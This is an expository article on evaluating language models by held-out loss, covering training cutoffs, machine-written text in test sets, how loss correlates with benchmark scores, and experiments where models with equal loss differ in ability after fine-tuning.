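Even a model's developers can get its cutoff wrong. In his first attempt at a pre-1840 model, Liu dated books by the dynasty names in their opening lines. The program wrongly matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting model, when given a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one current in 1840, continued with the next.

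### New text written by AI models

Text published after a model's training cutoff increasingly includes writing by AI models. Thomas and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on two large web collections and found that the estimated probability of machine authorship was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then rose sharply. Zhu and colleagues saw loss on new scientific papers drop around March 2024, when visits to ChatGPT peaked, and suggested that people had begun to write more like language models. The timing is only circumstantial evidence, but loss on newer text could fall for this reason even if models haven't improved.

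Rewriting experiments provide more direct evidence. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three AI systems rewrite personal narratives and used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of each version. The originals averaged 22.8, while the rewrites averaged 17.7 for GPT-5.4, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The drop for GPT-5.4 corresponds to roughly 8% fewer bits per token, and the drop for Gemini to between 1% and 2% fewer.

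Gzip is not a reliable control for this effect. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that, on 200 samples, GPT-2 had lower perplexity on machine text than on human text (30.2 against 40.0), but gzip compressed the machine text less (to 58.7% of its original size, against 54.1%). This may be because models choose predictable continuations but use a wider vocabulary.

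Models usually predict their own writing especially well, as *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) describes. A test set full of articles written with one company's system could therefore lower the loss of that company's other models more than the loss of competing models, which could change the rankings.

Results for GPT-2 may not apply to text from the newest models. Clark, Martin and Mahowald's *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that nine recent models all used rare word sequences more often than people do, which could make their text harder to predict. Evaluators can check whether the ranking of models changes when they leave out text that a detector flags as machine-written, although detectors make mistakes.

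### Comparing two models on old and new text

A careful evaluation tests all models on text from the same period, after the latest training cutoff among them. If a developer doesn't state the cutoff, the release date is a safe substitute. Testing several types of text separately shows whether a model is weak in general or only on recent events.

Evaluators also need to replace the test set regularly because, as Tan and colleagues warn, future models may train on the published texts. Scores are comparable only on the same text, so evaluators should rerun older models on each new set.

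Adding text from before both cutoffs can help to explain a result. Suppose model A has a cutoff of June 2024 and model B has one of December 2025. These invented figures give their losses on news in bits per byte:

| Model | News from 2023 | News from July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.58 | +0.02 |
| A minus B | −0.06 | +0.02 | +0.08 |

Model A predicts the old news better than model B but the new news worse. A's loss rose by 0.08 more than B's, and a change in the difficulty of the news can't explain that difference if it affects both models equally. If the 2026 articles were 0.03 easier to predict, for example, the increase in loss due to the text being new would be 0.13 for A and 0.05 for B, which is still a difference of 0.08.

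Subtraction assumes that harder text adds the same number of bits to both losses, while Liu's ratios assume that it raises both by the same percentage. By Liu's method, A's loss grew by a factor of 1.20 and B's by 1.04, so A's growth factor is about 1.16 times B's.

Model A may have memorised more of the 2023 articles, or it may know less about 2026 because its training data ends 18 months earlier than Model B's. Testing both models on mathematics papers from July 2026 could help distinguish these explanations, because the papers depend less on recent events. If A's loss on them were 0.49 and B's were 0.52, A would be better at predicting unfamiliar mathematics, and its older data would be the likelier reason for its higher loss on recent news. If A's loss were 0.54 instead, memorisation would more plausibly explain its lead on the old news.

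Monthly scores would also help distinguish memorisation from outdated knowledge. Memorisation stops improving scores as soon as the text is new to the model, while outdated knowledge worsens them more as the text gets further past the cutoff.

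## How closely loss tracks benchmark scores among base models

If a text is new to every model, evaluators can check whether the models that predict it best also score best on benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the first large comparison of this kind across developers in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They tested 31 open base models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters, including 19 general-purpose models, nine specialised in code and three in mathematics. Earlier comparisons had mostly used versions of one model, or models from one series, with the same tokenizer and training data.

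The researchers chose recent text to match each of three areas of ability, with roughly 100 million characters per area. They gave every model the same context of 1,900 tokens and measured bits per character, which almost equals bits per byte for English text. They then compared the result with each model's average score on the benchmarks for that area:

| Area | Text | Benchmarks | Models in the fit | Correlation | Typical error |
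|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | 5 | 19 | −0.935 | 1.9 points |
| Coding | Python code from GitHub | 3 | 28 | −0.937 | 4.0 points |
| Mathematical reasoning | Mathematics papers | 4 | 19 | −0.953 | 3.1 points |

The correlation is Pearson's, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line. At −1, the score would rise by the same amount for every equal reduction in loss. The typical error is the root-mean-square distance between a model's actual score and the score on the line. Averaged over the three areas, the correlation was −0.93 and the error 3.1 points. Changes in the wording of a prompt can shift a benchmark score by about two points, so the line for knowledge fits about as well as that variation allows.

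The correlation between loss and benchmark scores depends on using text that suits the benchmark. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code. The amount of text mattered less, and the correlation for knowledge scores stopped improving at about three million characters.

The mathematics fit also excludes three Qwen models, made by Alibaba, because they had probably trained on some of the benchmark questions. The evidence was the probability each model assigned to the 20% of tokens in each question that it predicted least well. If even those tokens have a high probability, the model probably trained on the question. All three models scored above the fitted line.

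The near-perfect line also depends on the format of the questions. It holds when the format is close to ordinary text prediction, but less well for MMLU as most people run it. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from US history to computer science, and evaluators normally show the model four options. To avoid rewarding models that had been trained on multiple-choice tests, Huang and colleagues left the options out of the prompt and took the one with the highest probability as a continuation of the question. With the normal format, the correlation weakens from −0.89 to −0.66, based on the scores in the paper's appendix. For example, Llama-1-65B and Qwen-72B have the same loss on web pages, 0.557 bits per character. They score 51.4 and 54.5 on MMLU without the options, but 63.6 and 77.4 with them.

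### A curve instead of a line

In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the coding comparison with newer code models and saw no clear correlation. They suspected that the benchmark scores were unreliable. A base model may be able to solve a problem but give its answer in a format the grading program can't read, or write "todo" instead of the code. Other base models score too well because their developers mixed instruction data into pretraining.

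Their remedy, Format Annealing, is a short round of extra training that teaches every model the same answer formats. The 4,995 examples consist of bug fixes, functions with descriptions, and solved programming problems. They come from sources that code models have usually trained on already, so they should add little new knowledge. After each pass through the examples, the researchers give the model a set of Python tasks and measure the share of answers that contain no usable code. They stop when that share falls to 1%, or after four passes. For StarCoder2-3B, the number of such answers fell from 136 to 1.

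Format Annealing can't completely separate familiarity with a format from ability. It uses some examples rewritten to match particular benchmarks, and even brief practice may help one model more than another. But it raised some models' scores and lowered others, bringing both groups closer to the fitted curve, as a correction for format and prior practice should.

The team then tested models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on nine benchmarks in which models write, repair and explain code or predict what it does. They measured loss on GitHub projects created between May and November 2024. The logarithm of the average score C, rather than the score itself, followed a straight line, with a correlation of −0.956:

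$$\log C = a - b\,L$$

Under this formula, each equal reduction in the loss L multiplies the score by the same factor. For example, if a reduction of 0.05 bits per character raises a score from 20% to 30%, the next 0.05 bits would raise it to 45%, and the next to 67.5%. A short stretch of such a curve looks straight, and Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier line was the tail of their curve.

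The curve can't continue indefinitely either, since one more step in this example would take the score above 100%. It also fits single tasks less well than the average across many tasks. The fits for SQL (a database language) and for code repair were poor, and on one multilingual benchmark OpenCoder-1.5B beat the larger OpenCoder-8B because of its C and C++ scores. Xuyang and colleagues conclude that loss isn't yet precise enough to calculate a model's score.

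### Eighty models on text from July 2026

The largest recent test is Uncheatable Eval, in which Tan and colleagues evaluated 80 base models on text from July 2026. The 14 categories cover English fiction, news, encyclopedia articles in English and in other languages, five kinds of scientific paper, and five kinds of file from software projects. Each category has 500 samples, each cut to at most 3,584 tokens.

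Compression improved steadily with size. If P is the number of parameters in billions, the best-fitting curve for the compression rate CR, in percent, is

$$\mathrm{CR} = 3.200\,P^{-0.290} + 5.328$$

Each doubling of size removes about 18% of the remaining distance to the floor of 5.328%, because $2^{-0.290}$ is 0.82. The curve gives 8.5% for a model with one billion parameters, 7.1% for eight billion and 6.5% for 32 billion. It accounts for 91.5% of the variation among the 80 models, with a typical error of 0.29 percentage points. The relation with size was steepest for code and shallowest for fiction. Size accounted for only 59% of the variation on encyclopedia articles in languages other than English, the lowest share for any type of text, probably because developers include very different amounts of foreign-language text in their training data.

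Tan and colleagues then compared compression with accuracy on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, in the usual format with answer options. They used Spearman's correlation, which depends only on how the models rank. For compression of scientific papers and code, the correlation was −0.884, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.942 to −0.783. For all 14 categories together, it was −0.871. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 80 models as independent, and 17 of them belong to the Qwen family.

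A single overall score also hides differences between types of text. Tan and colleagues examined residuals, which show whether a model compresses a type of text better or worse than expected. Models that did better than expected on scientific papers tended to do so on code too (correlation 0.838), and the same was true of news and fiction (0.812). Code and news were almost uncorrelated (−0.015). Encyclopedia articles fell between these two groups, but closer to news and fiction.

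In the paper's text, "expected" means expected from the model's overall score, but in a figure caption it means expected from the model's size. The caption's meaning is more plausible because residuals for encyclopedia articles correlate positively with those for all four other types. This would be very unlikely if the residuals were deviations from an overall average, since such deviations have to cancel out.

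Two models with the same overall score can have different strengths. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B compress the whole collection almost equally well, to 6.79% and 6.80%. But Llama is better on news (8.01% against 8.61%), and Qwen is better on C++ code (3.63% against 3.94%). Someone choosing a model for programming would learn more from its loss on code than from its overall loss.

The ranking can also depend on how long the documents are. Most language models use attention, which lets them look back at every earlier token in the context. Recurrent models instead summarise the earlier text in a memory of fixed size, and hybrid models combine the two methods. Tan and colleagues followed the compression rate through scientific papers of up to 32 kilobytes and measured how much it fell each time the position in the document doubled:

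| Model | Type | Change per doubling | Total change, from 1–2 to 16–32 KB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1-7B | Hybrid | −0.454 points | −1.807 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Attention | −0.426 points | −1.700 points |
| RWKV7-G1J-7.2B | Recurrent | −0.314 points | −1.266 points |

All three models predicted later text better, but the recurrent model improved least. Its compression rate was 0.07 points lower than Qwen's near the beginning of the papers and 0.37 points higher near the end. Older RWKV models trained on shorter contexts fell further behind. On the shorter samples in the main test, RWKV7-G1J-7.2B has a lower overall compression rate than Qwen3-8B, 6.71% versus 6.80%. Evaluators who care about work with long documents should therefore measure loss late in long documents.

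### How much of the correlation comes from size?

Larger models usually have lower loss and higher scores, so the two would correlate even if loss revealed nothing beyond a model's size. The sizes and scores that Huang and colleagues list make it possible to check this. For knowledge and common sense, the logarithm of the parameter count correlates with the average score at 0.93, as strongly as loss does. A partial correlation estimates what is left when size is held constant:

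$$r_{LS\cdot P}=\frac{r_{LS}-r_{LP}\,r_{SP}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{LP}^2)(1-r_{SP}^2)}}$$

Loss has a correlation of −0.935 with knowledge score and −0.908 with model size, measured as the logarithm of the parameter count. Size and score have a correlation of 0.926. Controlling for size, the partial correlation between loss and score is −0.60. Loss still helps to predict knowledge scores among models of equal size, but much less than the raw correlation of −0.935 suggests.

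Comparing only models of about the same size gives similar results. Among the seven models with six or seven billion parameters, the correlation between loss and knowledge score is −0.81, or −0.67 without Mistral-7B, which has the lowest loss and the highest score. Among the six largest models it is only −0.31, but their average scores all lie between 61.0 and 63.2. That range is not much wider than the fit's typical error, so there was little difference in scores for loss to predict.

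Loss tracks the average score much more closely than size does in the other two areas, coding and mathematics. Its correlation with the score is −0.94 for coding and −0.95 for mathematics, compared with only 0.33 and 0.55 for size. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Mistral-7B have nearly equal loss on Python code (0.316 and 0.310 bits per character) and similar coding scores (32.0 and 29.6), although Mistral-7B is more than five times as large. The coding and mathematics comparisons include specialised models, so models of the same size differ greatly in how much relevant text they trained on. Extra training on code lowers the loss on code and raises coding scores without changing the parameter count.

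Uncheatable Eval can't settle the question for MMLU, because Tan and colleagues don't report a correlation that controls for model size. Their models range from 135 million to 36 billion parameters, and a strong correlation is easier to get across such a wide range than among models of similar size.

Experiments that control the training data give better evidence than correlations between published models. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them repeatedly during training. When they plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against loss, all three sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer scored as well as a larger one with the same loss. They found the same pattern in 28 more models, with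 300 million to 6 billion parameters and varying amounts of training text.

This result depends on the training data being the same. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compares more than 6,000 saved versions of models and reports that training data largely determines how loss on one text relates to loss on another, while size and architecture have little influence. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "perplexity-capability correspondence" for the rule that models trained on the same data have equal ability when they have equal loss. Models from different developers are rarely trained on the same data, and with some training recipes loss no longer tracks ability.

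### Harder tests and larger models

MMLU mainly tests knowledge similar to what a model needs to predict encyclopedias and scientific papers, so a strong correlation between loss and MMLU scores doesn't show that loss predicts success at long calculations or large programming projects. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared loss on web text with scores on six hard benchmarks, including competition mathematics and olympiad programming. The rank correlation averaged only 0.36 in absolute value. But all 18 models had been post-trained for reasoning, so the low figure doesn't show how closely loss would track base models' scores on the same problems.

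None of these comparisons covers the most capable systems. The largest model in Uncheatable Eval's full table, Seed-OSS-36B, has 36.2 billion parameters, and the largest that Huang and colleagues tested has 72 billion. Much larger open models exist, and the developers of the leading commercial models don't publish their weights.

Extending the results to larger models would be risky even if compression still tracked ability, because the size curve flattens. It gives a compression rate of 6.17% at 100 billion parameters and 5.76% at a trillion. That difference of 0.41 points is not much more than the typical distance of 0.29 points between a model and the curve, so a tenfold difference in size could be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between developers.

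### Thresholds and S-shaped curves

The controlled experiments also show why a straight line is a poor general description of how scores relate to loss. On eight of the 12 benchmarks, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, and then scores began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems.

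Such thresholds could arise because accuracy scores a near miss the same as any other wrong answer. Du and colleagues therefore measured the probability models assigned to the correct option, which can rise gradually. That probability also began to improve at about the same loss. The 2.2 threshold applies only to their tokenizer and mixture of text, so it can't be used for other models.

Researchers often describe the whole path from guessing to mastery with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

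$$\text{score}(L)=c+\frac{d-c}{1+e^{(L-L_0)/w}}$$

Here c is the score from guessing, d is the highest score the curve can reach, $L_0$ is the loss at the midpoint, and w determines how gradual the rise is. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fits a separate curve for each benchmark, following the method Meta used for Llama 3. In that method, L is bits per byte on the benchmark task itself instead of on general text.

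In an invented multiple-choice test, let guessing give 25%, the ceiling be 90%, the midpoint be 0.60 bits per byte and w be 0.03:

| Loss in bits per byte | Score | Gain from the last 0.05 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 27% | |
| 0.65 | 35% | 8 points |
| 0.60 | 58% | 22 points |
| 0.55 | 80% | 22 points |
| 0.50 | 88% | 8 points |

The same reduction in loss raises scores almost three times as much in the middle of an S-shaped curve as near either end. Such a curve can also reconcile the earlier results. Its middle is nearly straight, like the line Huang and colleagues found. Its lower part rises almost exponentially above the score expected from guessing, which is close to zero for most coding tasks, so it resembles the curve Xuyang and colleagues found. Models on the flat part at the bottom appear to be below a threshold.

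Real tasks don't always follow such curves. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fluctuated, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or fell as loss improved. The details of the test also matter. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another that used different models and a different number of answer choices. Averaging over many benchmarks hides much of this irregularity, which helps explain why the averages correlate so well with loss.

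Even when scores rise smoothly, average loss may predict them badly. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the usual method assumes that one average contains all the relevant information and that the curve has a fixed shape. In *Capability Salience Vector* (2025), predictions from average loss missed MMLU scores by about 15 percentage points and school mathematics scores by about 27. Weighting some tokens more than others reduced these errors to about 4 and 8 points, but made predictions slightly worse for HellaSwag, a test of common sense that average loss already predicted well. The weights are learned from known models' benchmark scores, so this method needs benchmarks, unlike plain held-out loss.

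### Ranking models and measuring distances

Ranking models by loss requires only that ability always rises as loss falls, whereas measuring how far apart they are also requires knowing the shape of the curve. Spearman's correlation measures only how well the rankings by loss and by score agree. If loss and score are both roughly normally distributed, a correlation of −0.884 means that the model with the lower loss has the higher score in about 85% of randomly chosen pairs. That share is probably lower for the similar models people most often need to compare, because most pairs among Uncheatable Eval's 80 models differ greatly in size.

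Ranking models by loss can also go wrong because loss rises sharply when a model is confident in a wrong answer. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, showed that a more confident model needs a corresponding gain in accuracy to achieve a better perplexity. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. One is right 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.80, so its average loss is 0.72 bits per question. The other is right 85% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 0.99, so its average loss is higher, at 1.01 bits, even though it is more accurate.

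Measuring distances requires an interval scale, on which equal differences always mean the same thing. On the Celsius scale, for example, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. Gregory Lewis argues in the forum essay *General capability* (2026) that no existing measure of AI capability has this property. A student who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but not 50% better. A test that is only loosely related to mathematical ability can still rank the students, but measuring the distance between them would require an almost exact relation.

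Lewis applies the same argument to loss and compares it with human reaction time. Both have proper units, so a file of 500 bytes is half as long as one of 1,000, and one person can react twice as fast as another. But a person with half the reaction time isn't twice as intelligent, and a model with half the loss isn't twice as capable. The linear fit doesn't solve this problem, because it shows only that benchmark scores rise in proportion to the bits saved, not whether the step from 50% to 60% represents as much ability as the step from 80% to 90%.

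This is a strong objection to using loss to judge whether AI progress in general is speeding up or slowing down. If loss falls by the same amount each year, progress could be slowing, steady or accelerating, because we don't know how bits convert to ability. Lewis grants that people can often tell a large gap from a small one without an exact scale, and recommends asking about specific outcomes where possible. For a single task, researchers can measure the conversion. In the invented test above, reducing the loss from 0.65 to 0.60 bits per byte raises the share of correct answers from 35% to 58%, and anyone who needs those answers can judge how useful the increase is.

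## Base models with equal loss and unequal ability

Two base models can have the same held-out loss and still differ in ability. They may be strong on different types of text, as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B are. They may also respond differently to further training, which matters because most people use a model only after post-training. Researchers have produced both kinds of difference in controlled experiments, most of which keep the training data the same and change one aspect of the network or the training method.

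### The same average with different skills

*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) compared two networks with three billion parameters each, trained on the same 250 billion tokens. One had 512 narrow layers and the other had 128 layers that were twice as wide. The wide network had a clearly lower training loss, which is close to held-out loss if a model sees each text only once. But its average score on 14 benchmarks was 52.2, almost equal to the deep network's 52.3.

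The wide network did better on eight of the 14 benchmarks, including LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage (68.3 against 67.0), and HellaSwag, in which it picks the most likely continuation of a text (65.9 against 64.9). Both tasks are close to what loss measures. The deep network did better on MMLU (52.9 against 51.5) and on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems (38.1 against 35.3). Extra layers may help with multi-step reasoning because each layer can build on the results of the previous one.

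But the evidence for that is weak. GSM-8K has 1,319 questions, so a gap of 2.8 points is about one and a half standard errors. The two networks also had different learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights).

Chen and Wei's design, Keel, makes very deep networks easier to train. Each layer of a language model adds its output to its input. Keel multiplies the input by the number of layers before the addition and then rescales the sum, which keeps the training signal from fading on its way back to the early layers. At the lowest of three learning rates, a Keel network had a slightly higher training loss than a standard network of the same depth, but its average score was about one point higher.

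Keel's whole gain came from four tests: MMLU, CommonsenseQA and two Chinese exams. On the other ten, it was slightly worse on average. Huang and colleagues found that MMLU scores depend partly on how well a model handles the multiple-choice format, so Keel may simply have learned that format sooner. In two other comparisons, on public web text, Keel had the lower loss and the higher average score.

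The choice of held-out text can also affect which model has the lower loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, both web collections. With loss measured on C4, both groups followed the same curve relating loss to HellaSwag score. With loss measured on code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 scored much higher than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, changing the held-out text reversed which collection appeared better. RedPajama contains far more code than C4, which probably explains much of the effect.

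### Perfect predictions from a poor model

Even models that make the same predictions can differ in what they have learned. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed this with artificial text in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They generated sentences from a random grammar, so they knew the true probability of every word and the lowest possible loss. Their models filled in masked words instead of predicting the next one.

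The researchers tested each model by training a simple classifier to recover hidden grammatical categories from its internal representations, the numbers the network computes while processing a sentence. An ordinary model with 235 million parameters had a loss of 3.204 and reached 89.9% accuracy on one task and 49.2% on another. When they trained the same network with an extra objective meant to make it worse at such tasks, its loss was nearly the same, at 3.206, but its accuracy fell to 83.1% and 42.3%.

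A lookup table that gives every word its true probability has the lowest possible loss, 3.196, yet a classifier trained on its outputs reached only 71.2% and 39.7%. Useful information about the grammar was easier to extract from the ordinary model's representations than from the probabilities alone.

In the same experiments, larger models did better than smaller ones even when both had almost reached the minimum loss. Accuracy also kept rising with further training after the loss had stopped falling. No model of real text is known to be near its minimum loss, so these results show that models with nearly equal loss can differ in ability, but not how often they do in practice.

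### Higher loss, better results after fine-tuning

Weight decay is a training setting that keeps a model's weights small. At each step, training subtracts ηλw from every weight w, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay, usually 0.1. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of OLMo-2-1B, an open model, each trained on 210 billion tokens with a different λ. Each version then received the same supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) on six sets of worked reasoning problems.

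| λ | Held-out loss | Average base score | Rank after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | 61% | 3 |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 60% | 1 |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 56% | 2 |

Loss ranked the base models correctly on five benchmarks of common sense and language, but the model with the lowest loss came last after fine-tuning on reasoning. The model with λ = 1.0 had 10% higher perplexity than the one with λ = 0.1 but overtook it after fine-tuning.

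The model with λ = 0.1 came from an earlier project, so the runs may have differed in other small ways. But Han and colleagues saw the same advantage of stronger weight decay in four other groups of models, with up to four billion parameters. In the largest of these, the setting with the lowest loss also gave the best fine-tuned model. Models with lower loss tended to score higher after fine-tuning, and the reversals were exceptions to that trend.

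The learning-rate schedule can have a similar effect. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining because this reduces the loss. In *Pre-Training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) instead kept it constant after a short warm-up. They fine-tuned each model at its best learning rate. Some models also had mid-training, a later stage of pretraining on selected high-quality data.

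The table shows how the models with a constant rate differed from the best models with a falling rate. Loss is in nats per token and scores are in percentage points:

| Model and training | Loss | Base score | Fine-tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B with mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B with mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
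| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The constant learning rate gave a higher loss and a better fine-tuned model in all six comparisons. Each column uses the falling schedule that did best on that measure, so a single row can compare the constant-rate model with several others. Two 8B models allow a more direct comparison. Both had a constant rate in pretraining, and one then had a falling rate in mid-training. The falling rate lowered the loss by 0.102 and raised the base score by 2.1 points, but it lowered the fine-tuned score by 2.5 points.

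Loss was also a poor guide to the ability of some base models. Of the seven 8B models without mid-training, the three with the highest loss had the three best average scores before fine-tuning. Six of the seven had losses within 0.02 nats of each other, so loss did little to distinguish them.

### Training for too long

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had earlier found that longer pretraining can make a model worse after instruction tuning. They gave the same instruction tuning to versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in a single pretraining run. The base model improved throughout the run, but after tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of following instructions and about 2% worse on science questions than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. Its overall performance fell back to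 the level of the version trained on 1.5 trillion.

They did not see this "catastrophic overtraining" in OLMo-7B models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the 1B model, so the 7B model might show the effect only after much longer training, or not at all.

The OLMo-1B comparison is also flawed because the learning rate fell during the run, so later versions had lower rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters and lowered the rate to zero by the end of every run. Longer pretraining still made the models more fragile. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights raised perplexity more in models that had trained on more text.

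A lower learning rate for fine-tuning can reduce the damage, but the model may then learn the new task less well. In 30-million-parameter models fine-tuned at the rate that worked best for each of six new tasks, very long pretraining eventually worsened perplexity on general web text for four tasks and on the new task itself for two.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion later supported the basic finding in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), but attributed the fragility to the falling learning rate in pretraining. Springer and colleagues' results with small models don't rule this out, since a longer run with a falling rate also spends more steps at low rates. Yano and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because their constant-rate models kept their advantage after 2 trillion tokens.

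### Why some models lose more in fine-tuning

Both explanations concern how much a model's loss rises when its weights change. If a small change raises the loss sharply, the model is said to be in a sharp minimum, and otherwise in a flat one. For a random change with variance s² in each weight, the expected rise is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,s^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and its trace, Tr(H), is the total curvature over all weights. Doubling the trace doubles the damage from the same random change. Fine-tuning doesn't change weights at random, but it also moves them away from the values that pretraining found.

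Several of the experiments measured this curvature. In Liu and colleagues' artificial text, the deliberately worsened model had a trace of 19.3, compared with 8.0 for the ordinary model with equal loss. Yano and colleagues found that models trained with a falling learning rate ended in minima two to three times as sharp as those trained with a constant rate. Among their 1B models, sharpness had a correlation of −0.71 with the score after fine-tuning, but they compared only seven schedules, so chance could explain a correlation of this size.

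Springer and colleagues used a simple linear network to show how longer pretraining could cause fragility. The network learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Suppose that $\sigma_n$ is the strength of the nth feature, d is the width of the network and γ² is the variance of noise added to its weights. Learning the nth feature then changes the noisy network's loss by at least

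$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

This is positive once $\sigma_n$ falls below $2d\gamma^2$. From then on, each new feature improves the original network but makes the noisy one worse, because the damage from noise outweighs the feature's benefit.

Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about one billion parameters at different learning rates and compared them at points where they fitted the new data equally well. The models trained at higher learning rates had lost more of their general ability. A higher learning rate means larger steps. A larger step changes a model's internal representations roughly in proportion to its size, but the improvement on the new data grows more slowly, so larger steps cause more change for the same improvement.

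Flatness probably isn't the whole explanation. Rofin and colleagues note that its relation to performance on new data may not be straightforward. Han and colleagues suggest other reasons why weight decay improves fine-tuning. Models trained with stronger decay fitted their training text less closely, and simple classifiers could identify a text's topic and sentiment more accurately from those models' representations. Because they varied the weight decay itself, they have good evidence that it improves fine-tuning, but their evidence for these explanations is only correlational.

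Liu and colleagues found that longer training led to flatter minima and better models, whereas Springer and colleagues found that it made models more fragile. Springer and colleagues see no contradiction, because Liu's models had already reached their minimum loss, which rarely happens in pretraining on web text.

### Lower loss helps on average but doesn't order close runs

In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a more ordinary case, in which lower loss was only loosely associated with better scores. They trained models with 150 million parameters for many passes over the same 75 million tokens. With unaltered text, held-out loss was lowest after 16 passes and then rose as the model memorised the data. To delay this, they replaced some tokens at random, reversed half of the samples, or had the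 model predict a token up to five places ahead.

| Change to the training text | Held-out loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.000 | 41.0% |
| Reversed | 3.910 | 42.5% |
| 15% random tokens, further ahead | 3.909 | 41.2% |
| 15% random tokens, reversed | 3.884 | 41.2% |
| Further ahead | 3.870 | 43.3% |
| 15% random tokens | 3.826 | 42.5% |
| Reversed, further ahead | 3.824 | 42.1% |
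| 5% random tokens, reversed, further ahead | 3.792 | 42.9% |

All seven changes lowered the loss and raised the average accuracy, but the model with the lowest loss had the second-highest accuracy, and the most accurate model had the fourth-lowest loss. The correlation between loss and accuracy is −0.64 across all eight models and −0.46 without the unaltered model.

The scores are too noisy to show that selecting by loss picks the wrong model. Random guessing would average 40% on these five benchmarks, and the best model scored only 3.3 points higher. One benchmark, COPA, has just 100 questions, and scores on it ranged from 50% to 60%. Without COPA, the model trained on 15% random tokens comes first, and the model trained on unaltered data is no longer last. Chen and colleagues therefore treat loss as their main measure and the benchmarks as supporting evidence.

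### How large a difference in loss is reliable?

The effects on scores are small compared with the differences between published models. A constant learning rate improved fine-tuned scores by 0.3 to 1.4 points over the best alternative. Huang and colleagues fitted straight lines to the scores of published base models, and a typical model's score is two to four points off the line. Choices such as weight decay and the learning-rate schedule could explain part of that scatter, but they don't undermine the overall correlation.

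The differences in loss are harder to dismiss. At four bytes per token, the 8B model's extra loss of 0.127 nats per token is about 0.046 bits per byte. On the curve Tan and colleagues fitted to loss and model size, that increase would make an 8B model look like one with about three billion parameters. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, but anyone ranking base models by loss could seriously underrate one whose developer released it before lowering the learning rate.

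These reversals seem to conflict with the correspondence between perplexity and capability, which Lourie and colleagues extend even to models with different training settings and tokenizers, as long as the training data is the same. Much of the conflict probably disappears because the correspondence is a broad trend among base models, whereas most of the reversals are between similar models and appear only after fine-tuning. The deep and wide networks are a more direct exception, but a small one, since their averages are equal.

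A narrow range of losses can hide a real trend. In 2025, Lourie and colleagues found no relation between loss and scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, among models with similar losses. The relation was clearer in another set of models with a wider range of losses. Some of the irregularity they found across 46 tasks may have the same cause. Better-chosen metrics can also reduce this irregularity, though Lourie and colleagues wrote in their 2026 paper that such metrics don't eliminate it.

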